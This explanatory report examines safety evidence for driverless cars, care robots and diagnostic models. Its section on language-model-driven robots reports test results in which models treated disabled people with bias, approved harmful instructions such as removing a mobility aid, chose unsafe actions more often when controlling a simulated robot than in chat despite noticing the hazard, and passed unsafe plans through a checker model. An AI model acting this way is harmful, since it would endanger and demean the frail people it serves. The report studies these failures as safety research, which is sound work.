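Jang found a sign that the wording matters. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given just the companies' written accounts identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of those crashes. Jang therefore used the contact points for the paper's main result on rear-end crashes, that driverless cars struck other vehicles about an eighth as often as they were struck. Teoh and colleagues judged who struck whom from the written accounts, so that part of their study may be slanted in the same way. Their overall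 crash rate is less affected because they counted crashes regardless of blame.

Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence, since injured people have a reason to file them and insurers have a reason to check them. A comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This partly answers the complaint about using the average driver as a benchmark, but not the complaint about Waymo's involvement. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, is still asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims.

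None of these objections comes close to overturning the result for injuries on city streets. The evidence on deaths is weaker because there are far fewer of them.

### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

Suppose that a fleet causes *r* deaths per mile on average and that the deaths are independent. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the fleet has to drive far enough that a fleet with rate *r* would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

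e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked the best-known example in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles:

2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

The number of miles needed depends on the human rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts that rate between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and at 1.4 the requirement would be 214 million miles.

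The formula assumes that nobody dies. Each death raises the distance needed to reach the same conclusion at the same confidence:

| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1,556 million |

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance needed to prove safety if there have been no deaths. But Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. It reports three crashes that caused serious injury or worse, a count that includes any fatal crashes except those for which it could not obtain the police report. One death in those three crashes would raise the distance needed to 435 million miles.

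Even a fleet much safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If Waymo's cars killed 80% fewer people per mile than human drivers, in line with their injury record, they would have only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

Proving a modest improvement is harder still. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one, it would cause 0.8N deaths over a distance in which human drivers would cause N, a gap of 0.2N. Such a count varies by chance by roughly √N. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test succeeds, the gap has to be about 2.4 × √N. Setting 0.2N equal to 2.4 × √N gives N = 144, or about 13 billion miles. Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need 65 years to cover the distance.

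The 1.09 figure is not quite the right benchmark for Waymo either, because it counts people killed on all roads in the country. Waymo's method counts each vehicle involved in a crash, so a fatal collision between two human-driven cars counts twice in the human rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on comparable city roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the zero-failure requirement drops to about 136 million miles.

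No fatal crash of a driverless car was found from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. This is weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six. Waymo's cars pass this version of the test if they have been in none or one, and narrowly fail it if they have been in two.

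In the meantime, Waymo offers its serious-injury rate and crash simulations as indirect evidence. The injury rate is relevant because serious injuries and deaths often happen in similar situations. For the simulations, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but human drivers caused the original crashes, so simulating them cannot reveal a fatal mistake of a kind that people don't make.

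### Why a good average can sit beside a dangerous defect

Waymo's data page gives running totals, so subtracting the March 2026 edition's totals from the June edition's gives the figures for the latest quarter. Waymo's cars drove 51 million miles that quarter and had about 27 injury crashes, 83% fewer than the 161 or so that human drivers would have had. None of those injury crashes were serious, whereas human drivers would have had about eight serious ones. The subtraction is rough because Waymo can revise its figures for human drivers between editions.

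Suppose a defect appears only in one rare situation, which the fleet meets 1,000 times in the quarter, with a 1 in 500 chance each time that someone is hurt. The defect would add about two injury crashes, raising the total from 27 to 29 and lowering the reduction from 83% to 82%. Nobody could detect the defect from the total, because a count of 27 would commonly vary by five in either direction by chance. But no regulator would accept a car that injured someone once in every 500 encounters with, say, a school crossing.

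The known defects had even less effect on the crash rate. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the school bus defect or the autumn's freeway incursions, and near misses don't count as crashes. Its comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, so it could not have shown a danger to road workers there.

Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo has relied on the 95% and 82% figures in earlier disputes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not consider the average sufficient. Before it reopens the freeways, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo would need evidence about these situations even if its overall record were twice as good.

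Software updates also make a safety record harder to rely on, because a new release can introduce faults that earlier versions didn't have. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and points out that most of them are recent. But its cars had driven 100 million miles on earlier software by July 2025, according to NHTSA, and the following month's release made them drive past stopped school buses.

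Taken strictly, this would mean the count restarts at zero with each release. Waymo would then need 16 months at its present pace to collect 275 million miles, and it would have replaced the software again by then. Ignoring the problem is no better, because a dangerous update would then be judged by the safety record of earlier versions.

A middle course is to count old miles as evidence for the parts of the driving that an update leaves alone, and to ask for new evidence about whatever it might have changed. This is hard because an update can affect behavior that it wasn't meant to change. The August release altered prediction, and the failure appeared in how the cars waited for buses. Results from the latest quarter show that recent software has not lost the advantage in injury crashes, but one quarter has too few miles to show the same for deaths. At the 1.09 rate, human drivers would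 cause about half a death over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would get through most quarters without one.

### What other operators do not publish

Waymo's safety record doesn't show how safe its competitors are. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco, where Waymo and Cruise both had permits to run driverless cars. Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber, while Cruise's crashed much more often. The samples were small, about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, and many of the crashes were minor, but the difference between the two companies was large.

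Nobody can repeat this comparison properly for the companies operating today. The law requires them to report crashes, but not how many miles they drive or whether a human supervised those miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the other companies' crash rates are impossible to know. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026), a sceptical article on the study, names Tesla and Amazon's Zoox among the operators that nobody could compare.

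Raw crash counts are nearly useless for judging safety without the number of miles driven. In the IIHS sample, Zoox had 10 crashes serious enough to report and Waymo had 89, including those with a human supervisor on board. Ten crashes would be a quarter of the human rate if the cars had driven ten million miles, but more than twice the human rate if they had driven one million.

Tesla's crash record is especially confusing because most of its cars on the road use driver assistance, which requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. Federal data list driver-assistance crashes separately, and most of them involve Teslas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this to the size of Tesla's fleet rather than to a higher risk per mile. Even if Tesla published the miles driven with driver assistance, a low crash rate would not show that the cars could drive safely unsupervised,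 because the person can brake in time to prevent crashes that the software would have had alone.

Mileage figures would not fix every problem with the crash records. Companies black out parts of nearly all the written accounts of their crashes, and some accounts entirely. They also fill in the forms differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that searching the 2021 to 2024 records for driverless crashes by selecting "none" would return 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Tow-aways are also an unreliable sign of a serious crash, because a company may tow a lightly damaged car that can no longer drive itself.

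A fair comparison would need each operator's driverless miles, broken down by place and type of road, and separate figures for supervised driving. It would also help to know how often a supervisor or remote worker had to step in. Until operators publish these figures, nobody can say whether Tesla's or Zoox's driverless cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

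A crash rate also cannot show whether a car drove well in a particular case. On 23 January 2026, near a school in Santa Monica, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said in a blog post that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the child, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

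The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model. Waymo compares its software with a simulated driver who is sober and already looking at the danger, a more demanding standard than the average driver in its crash statistics. A car braking hard on a dry road slows by about 7.5 metres per second every second. It needs about 3.4 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 1.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. The simulated driver therefore starts braking about two metres later, which at 17 mph is a little under 0.3 seconds. Software plausibly reacts that much faster than a person who has to move a foot to the brake.

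But the comparison starts the human driver at the car's speed. On the same assumptions, a driver who needed one second to react but had already slowed to 12 mph because of the school would have stopped about a metre and a half short of the child. A small difference in initial speed matters more here than the faster reaction.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the agency's ongoing investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, how the system is meant to behave in school zones, whether it keeps to the speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB has opened its own investigation.

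## Care robots in homes and wards

A care robot is a machine that helps an old, ill or disabled person directly, or helps whoever looks after them. Japan's economy ministry, which has subsidised the development of these machines, counts a device as a robot only if it senses information, makes decisions based on it and acts physically in response, so an ordinary hoist does not qualify. Many care robots have to touch people, which a driverless car should never do. The people they touch are often frail, and some cannot move out of the way or say that something hurts.

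Japan also has unusually good figures on how many care homes use robots. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. The percentages in the table come from this paper.

| Kind | What it does | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Detects that someone has left the bed, fallen or needs help | 14.9% of Japanese nursing homes in 2017 |
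| Lifting aid | Helps to move a person, for example from bed to wheelchair; the care worker wears some types | 7.7% |
| Mobility aid | Helps a resident to move around, use the toilet or bathe | 5.3% |
| Companion | Talks to a person or comforts them | 2.8% |
| Feeding arm | Carries food from a plate to the mouth | Two established commercial models; more capable arms in trials |
| Mobile helper | Fetches, carries and tidies | Mostly research machines; humanoids on sale for the home since October 2025 |

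Adoption in Japan has probably grown since 2017. Experience Life's *Pumping Irony Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes*, a magazine article about research, reports mobility robots in about 26% of nursing homes and transfer robots in a similar share, which would be several times the earlier figures. However, 26% is also the share of homes that had any robot in 2017, so the article may misreport that older figure.

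Many of the machines in the survey were probably modest. Local governments typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), which helps considerably with a bed monitor but very little with a humanoid. More ambitious devices often stay in the laboratory for years. *Autonomous Rollator* (2021) reports laboratory tests of a robotic walking frame with older people and carers, but the trial in a working nursing home was still only planned.

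Companion robots have moved into homes more easily, since they do not need to touch anyone. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) describes a pilot in which a low-cost robot guided people through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises at home. The researchers wanted to know whether people could use the robot with little help and whether engineers could maintain it remotely.

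### Who is moving the robot

Someone watching a care robot often cannot tell whether software or another person is moving it. In autonomous operation, software chooses and carries out the movements, while in teleoperation a person steers the robot's limbs, sometimes from another city. Teleoperation involves more direct control than the remote assistance that Waymo's cars receive. *Designing for Caregiving* (2022) describes the care robots of the time as mainly autonomous, though some let a distant caregiver operate the robot or talk to a resident through it.

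NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X, combines the two. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body. 1X sells it for household chores, not for care, but frail people will live in some of the homes that have one. In April, 1X (2026) announced that it had begun full-scale production and planned to make its first deliveries to customers in 2026. It said it had sold its first year's output of more than 10,000 robots in five days.

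SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, reports that 1X's robot NEO will manage only basic tasks alone at first, and that 1X has blocked cooking entirely. For a task NEO has not learned, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who wears a virtual reality headset and sees the home through cameras in the robot's head. The owner has to let the employee in each time. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* offers the rule of thumb that NEO probably needs a human operator for any task longer than 30 seconds. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month.

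At an early press test, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person controlled all of these movements, so the test revealed little about the software's judgement, but it did show that human judgement cannot make up for a slow and unsteady body. NEO's hands are more advanced. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, credits them with touch sensing and force control, and thinks reliable autonomy is still missing.

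An operator in another building also depends on the connection. If it fails while the robot is carrying a saucepan or holding someone's elbow on the stairs, the software has to take over with little information about what the operator intended.

### Feeding someone, step by step

Researchers have described feeding in more practical detail than most other physical care tasks. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, presents a robot that lets the user decide what to eat and when, while software controls most of the movement. Two men with spinal cord injuries, Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, helped to design the robot and are among the paper's authors. The system costs about $50,000. Its arm attaches to a wheelchair or a hospital table and has a camera near the wrist and a fork with a force sensor.

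The user taps a piece of food in a live picture on a phone, then chooses one of three outlines of it that the software suggests. The arm stabs the food using one of seven stored movements and moves to a point in front of the user. Once the software has found the user's face, the arm carries the fork in a straight line towards the mouth. It stops just short, and the user leans forward to take the bite.

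Finding Ko's mouth was harder in his home than the designers expected. Windows, lamps and white surfaces produced backlight and shadows. Reflections from his forehead made the software detect faces where there were none, until a caregiver put a cap on his head. In some light he did not want the arm to approach by itself, because it might come near his eyes. Such errors may affect some people more than others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which the software that social robots use to detect people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin.

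The arm then needs a path. Ko had a mouth-operated joystick near his face and usually a laptop or phone in front of him, so the arm was sometimes, in his words, "threading a needle". The software also rejected any path that turned a joint too far, and in some positions this left no path to the food. A carer would move the laptop without thinking about it, but when Ko used the robot he had to ask someone to move it.

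The feeding robot's software stops a movement when the measured force passes a limit. The limit is 1 newton near the face, roughly the weight of a small apple, and around 50 newtons when the fork is stabbing food. Piercing a carrot takes more than 1 newton, but 50 newtons could injure a mouth, so safety depends on the software correctly identifying which stage the robot has reached. A sensor on the fork is also less useful if the arm's elbow catches on something.

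A feeding robot cannot detect discomfort from force alone, because a bite and a muscle spasm can both push a fork sideways. A team at Cornell University built a robot for people who may be unable to lean forward, so the utensil has to enter the mouth. According to IoT World Today's *Robot Helps Feed Patients with Mobility Issues*, the system can tell a spasm from an intentional bite. Nanavati's robot relies on the user to object. Some users control it by voice or with a joystick in the mouth and cannot use either while chewing, so Nanavati's team mounts a separate emergency button within the user's reach.

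The last safeguard is an automatic stop. A supervisory program checks the robot 60 times a second, and the arm halts if no "all clear" message arrives for half a second. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel 5 centimetres in that time. Halting is nearly always a good response while the fork is still on its way to the mouth, because the user can turn away and wait, but it is less good when the fork is already in the user's mouth.

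### When stopping can injure someone

Stopping is a much worse response for a robot that lifts or steadies people. A 70-kilogram person presses on a lifting robot with nearly 700 newtons, so the robot cannot work under a force limit of a few newtons. The force that safely supports the thighs could break a rib if the sling or arm has slipped.

The right response to a fault also changes during the lift:

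| Moment of the fault | If the robot freezes | If the robot lets go | Usually better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supports are in place, but the bed still carries the weight | The person waits, perhaps pinned | The person lies back | Let go |
| The person is half lifted | The person hangs, with pressure on the chest or under the arms | The person falls | Lower them slowly onto the bed |
| The person is just above the wheelchair | The person hangs over the seat | The person drops and may slide off | Finish the movement |

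A person dropped from 40 centimetres reaches the seat or floor in less than three tenths of a second, too fast for any carer to react. To lower someone gently after a fault, the robot has to keep some power and control. It also has to detect correctly how far the lift has gone, but a faulty sensor may be why it is stopping.

A robot steadying a person who is walking has even less time to respond. If the person stumbles, its arm must resist the fall immediately, and waiting half a second for an "all clear" message could use up most of the time available. If the robot classifies the sudden load as a dangerous collision and goes limp, it would remove the support just when the person needs it. Humanoids that balance on two legs have this problem even when they are holding nobody, because cutting their motors would make them fall, possibly onto a person beside them.

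### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

Nanavati and colleagues first tested their robot in a university cafeteria, offices and a conference room, where Ko and five people with motor impairments each ate one meal using it. Ko then used it at home for five days and fed himself ten meals. *RAF-HI* describes a trial in which a team from Case Western Reserve University and its partners took a different robot onto a hospital ward for people with spinal cord injuries. That robot's software recognises food using models including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

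| Trial | People and meals | Attempts that picked up food | Deliveries that reached the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| University rooms | 6 people, 6 meals | 137 of 182 (75%) | 94% for one user, 100% for the other five |
| Ko's home | 1 person, 10 meals | 80% or better in 5 meals without manual control | 80% or better in 6 meals without manual control |
| Hospital ward | 2 inpatients, 8 meals | 182 of 206 (88%) | 159 of 182 (87%) |

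Together, the two rates mean that 159 of 206 attempts on the ward (77%) ended with food at the patient's mouth. Most of the rest were probably harmless. If a piece of broccoli rolls off the fork, the user loses a minute. But a fork in the eye would also count as just one failed delivery.

People had to step in often. In the university rooms, researchers intervened 24 times in six meals, 15 of them physically, for instance to move the plate or straighten the fork. The users dealt with another 47 problems themselves, 22 of them in one meal where pop-ups kept covering the app on the user's phone. The hospital trial needed 36 interventions in eight meals, or 4.5 a meal. The two teams may have counted differently, but neither robot could yet feed someone who was alone in the room.

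The breakdowns at Ko's home had ordinary causes. In one case, a screw hole on the camera's housing was damaged in transit, which left the camera slightly out of line. An error of three degrees could put the fork 5 millimetres off centre, enough for the food to roll away. Ko worked around many of the problems. When the software could not find his face reliably, he set the arm's waiting position so that he could bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint with one button.

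Ko could eat while watching television, but not while working, which he had hoped to do. An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", where a caregiver stands by to help from time to time. Ko said, "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated". Bites in the university trial typically took between one minute and nearly two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

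The hospital patients were less satisfied, although their robot had picked up food more reliably than Nanavati's. They rated the mental effort at 42.9 on a scale where 37 is typical, and the system's usability at an average of 47.5 out of 100, which counts as an F. Ko had helped to design his robot, and he had more chance to adjust it over several days than a patient on a ward has.

Earlier studies were on a similar scale. The robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) fed nine able-bodied people and eight with motor impairments, and spent three days in one man's home. The Cornell robot fed 13 people in a laboratory, a medical centre and a private home, which the team called one of the most extensive real-world evaluations of an autonomous feeding robot with the people who need one. Two cheaper table-top arms are on sale, the Obi ($8,625) and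 the Neater Eater ($6,500). Most of their commercial rivals have disappeared. Nanavati and colleagues suggest this may be because the rivals' fixed movements missed food, dropped it or strained users' necks. Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026) note that users still cannot adapt many commercial feeders as fully as a research arm.

These trials were easier than everyday use. Researchers set up the robot, cut the food into bite-sized pieces and monitored the software throughout. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues point out in *FEAST* that meals at home also involve drinking, wiping the mouth and talking to other people. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) argues that trials should measure the burden on users and staff, recovery from failures and long-term reliability as well as accuracy. A five-day trial with one determined user begins to do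 this, but it cannot show what happens in the sixth month, when the novelty has worn off and no researchers are present.

### Robots that take orders in plain language

Some newer robots use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to decide what to do. In one method, developers give the model a list of actions the robot can perform, such as going to the table or placing the apple. The model estimates how much each action would help with the request, and the robot carries out a suitable one. A user can then ask for almost anything in ordinary words. This is convenient for someone who cannot use a keyboard, but it also means nobody can test every possible request in advance.

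Azeem and colleagues tested how such models treat different people. They asked GPT-3.5 what facial expression a robot should show to each person. For most people it chose neutral or happy, but for blind people it chose pity. When they asked which of two people should cook dinner, it strongly favoured the one without a disability, although many disabled people cook. It also predicted that an autistic person would want a robot to stay far away. A care robot that acted on these answers would insult some of the people it served and might keep its distance from someone who needed help.

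They also gave models harmful instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid. Every model failed, though approving a single harmful or impossible task was enough to fail. The researchers justified this strict standard by comparison with aircraft, where one critical fault in an early test grounds the design. Such a test shows that a fault exists, but not how often people would encounter it. The bias results come from GPT-3.5 and a small model called Mistral 7B, both long out of date, and newer models may do better.

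Newer models still make dangerous choices in simulation. *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests from November, gave six leading models 11 household and laboratory tasks, each with a hidden hazard. When the models answered in a chat, they chose an unsafe action 14% of the time. With the same information about the hazard, they did so 47% of the time when controlling a simulated robot. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the other three stayed level, the open-weight models' rate of unsafe choices must have risen by about 66 percentage points on average.

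In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had identified the hazard before it acted. Waymo's cars similarly detected a stopped school bus and drove round it. Better cameras would not fix this kind of failure. A maker who tests a model's safety by asking it questions could also approve a model that behaves quite differently when it controls a robot.

Another approach is to have a second model check each plan before the robot carries it out. *EMBGuard* (2026) tests two small models built for this. The larger one approved 61.5% of the safe plans, compared with 42.8% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 7.9% of the plans it approved were unsafe. It identified the hazard correctly only 23.4% of the time, and the smaller model only 6.6%. These errors matter for home robots because a model that runs inside the robot, and so keeps working when the internet fails, usually has to be small.

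All these results come from questions, pictures or simulations. They show that a language model cannot yet be the only safeguard when a robot is asked to do something that could injure a person. A robot can still use a language model to recognise pasta, as the hospital feeding robot did, if simpler software limits where the arm can go and how hard it can push.

### Missed falls and false alarms

A robot that only monitors people can still harm them by failing to call for help. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023) describes Hobbit, a European home robot for older people whose main purpose was to give its user a "feeling of safety and being supported". This aim is worthwhile if the user really is safer. But if the robot misses falls, a user who feels safe may stop wearing an alarm button, or a reassured daughter may ring less often.

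An invented example shows how this can happen in a care home. Suppose staff make rounds every two hours at night. A resident who falls waits an hour on average before someone finds her, and two hours at worst. The home then installs monitors that detect 95% of falls and bring help within five minutes, and it stops the rounds. If she falls at a random time in an eight-hour night and the monitor misses it, she lies on the floor until morning, four hours on average. The average wait over all falls becomes:

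0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 240 = about 17 minutes.

The average wait has fallen from an hour to 17 minutes, but the longest has risen from two hours to eight. If the home had kept the rounds alongside the monitor, the average would have been about 8 minutes and the longest wait still two hours. The monitor is the same in both cases, so the harm comes from stopping the rounds because people trusted it.

False alarms have the opposite effect on staff. Suppose a home with 60 residents has two falls a week, and each resident's monitor gives one false alarm every two days. Staff then receive about 210 false alarms a week and two real ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 signals a fall. Even conscientious staff will begin to finish other tasks before responding. The maker can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more falls, especially slow ones in which a person slides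 down the side of a bed.

A companion robot can falsely reassure people through conversation. If a resident tells it that her chest feels tight and it replies with a cheerful remark about the weather, she may think she has reported the symptom even though nobody else has heard about it.

### What the robots do for staff

Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, and the strongest argument for care robots is that they might ease the load on the workers it has. This is hard to measure, because care homes that buy robots differ from those that do not. In Eggleston and colleagues' survey, the homes that bought robots were larger and more likely to have a human resources manager and to be raising wages to keep staff. Any of these differences could make a home a better place to work, even without robots.

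The researchers addressed this by using differences in robot subsidies between Japan's prefectures, its main regional governments. A home in a prefecture that planned to subsidise many robots was more likely to have one, for reasons that had little to do with how it treated its staff. The comparison suggested that robots made it easier to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. In the raw figures, 31% of homes with robots and 33% of homes without them reported retention as a problem, which is no real difference. The finding therefore depends on the assumption that the subsidies affected staffing only through robots. The researchers support this assumption by showing that prefectures with and without subsidies were otherwise similar.

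Experience Life reports that robots also lowered labour costs, partly because mobility robots reduced the need for experienced, better-paid workers. Owners may welcome this more than workers do. If the experienced workers leave, the home has fewer people who can take over when a robot fails.

The anthropologist James Wright reached a gloomier conclusion after seven months in a Japanese care home, where he studied how staff worked before and after three robots arrived: a lifting robot called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper. In *Relatives and Robots* (Wright and Danely), he describes the attempt to introduce them as a failure. The robots were supposed to save staff time, but staff also had to look after them, and the director decided that none of them had saved enough. The home had good reason to want Hug to succeed, because lifting was the hardest part of the job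 there and some residents needed it eight times a day.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different robots. The most common robots in the national survey were monitors, which run on their own until something happens, but staff have to fetch and position a lifting robot each time and supervise sessions with Paro, the robot seal. Wright observed the work directly, which is not possible in a survey of managers, but one home may not be typical. Robots can also benefit residents without saving staff time, since a resident may enjoy Paro even if a care worker has to sit with her.

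Ko's home trial also had mixed results. One caregiver did the laundry while Ko ate, which she could not have done while feeding him. Another said that when he was in a rush, they had no time to set up the robot and had to feed him themselves. Ko expected caregivers to refuse to use the robot if setting it up took too long, and thought this would be reasonable. Developers sometimes overlook the people around the user. *Designing for Caregiving* describes a trial of a robot called Hector, which helped older adults with cognitive impairments. They liked it, but their families wanted to be able to set it up and control it themselves.

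### How little anyone knows about injuries

Driverless cars have a public crash record and, in Waymo's case, published mileage. Care robots seem to have no comparable record of injuries relative to hours of use. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) warns, without counting actual injuries, that a small error of perception or movement could seriously injure someone at home, and it considers safety monitoring underdeveloped.

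The low number of reported injuries is very weak evidence that care robots are safe. Few homes have robots that lift or feed people, so there may have been few chances for anyone to get hurt. Injuries may also go unrecorded. When a resident falls beside a robotic walking frame, the home may log it as an ordinary fall, because residents also fall without robots. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to explain a bruise. If a family returns a robot that frightened them, the maker may record only that the customer was dissatisfied.

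The feeding trials are too small to show that injuries are rare. In the university and hospital trials, robots made about 319 deliveries towards people's mouths. Even if none of these hurt anyone, the calculation used earlier for driverless cars would rule out only an injury rate above about 3 in 319, or one in 106. At that rate, someone who takes 75 bites a day would be injured about every day and a half. To show with 95% confidence that such a person would suffer less than one injury a year, researchers would need about 82,000 deliveries without an injury. They could reach that number if three people ate every meal with the robot for a year and nobody changed the software during that time.

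## Why diagnostic models fail in new hospitals

A diagnostic model is software that uses images, test results or medical records to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease or soon develop it. It usually does one narrow task, unlike a chatbot that answers medical questions. Hospitals keep records of who turned out to be ill, so researchers can measure the errors of these models far better than those of care robots. Some models have done much worse in practice than their makers reported, but others have helped doctors find more disease in studies of more than 100,000 people.

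### From training data to treatment

Developers train a diagnostic model on past cases, each with an input, such as a chest X-ray, and a label giving the diagnosis, such as "pneumonia". For breast cancer the label can come from a biopsy, which is close to certain, but for pneumonia it may come from a program that searches the radiologist's written report for the word. The model learns to reproduce the labels, including any mistakes in them.

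Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. The trained model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert. Someone then has to read the alert, believe it and act on it, for example by ordering blood tests or starting antibiotics. An accurate score doesn't help if the doctor has already started treatment or the nurse has stopped reading the alerts.

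*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients who get an alert, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients who do not. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as in a fall monitor. Researchers often summarise a model's performance across all thresholds with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

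### Why most alerts can be wrong

A nurse looking at an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are right, and it depends on how common the disease is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose that a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients:

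| Patients who are ill | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. If it moves from a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease to a general clinic where 1% do, the share of its alerts that are right falls from half to about one in twelve. Its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1% for half the alerts to be right in the general clinic.

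A low predictive value may be acceptable if checking an alert is quick and harmless, but much less so if each alert leads to a biopsy or if there are so many alerts that staff stop checking them.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Sensitivity and specificity often change in a new hospital, although the calculation above assumes they stay the same. They change because of distribution shift, which means that the patients, the machines or the staff's habits differ from those in the training data. The damage is worse with *shortcut learning*, in which the model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it.

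For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

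The AUC of 0.931 overstated the network's performance even at the two hospitals it came from. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would have reached 0.861 on the combined test.

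Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the marker that labels the left or right side of the body.

To check whether the pneumonia network could exploit this, the researchers built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in every group but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on its home data but no better in Indiana.

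A model does not always get worse when it moves to a new hospital. Networks trained at just one of the hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained, although the Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few for a precise comparison. The combined network scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network, so combining two hospitals may have helped, but it would have been a mistake to expect a score of 0.931 there.

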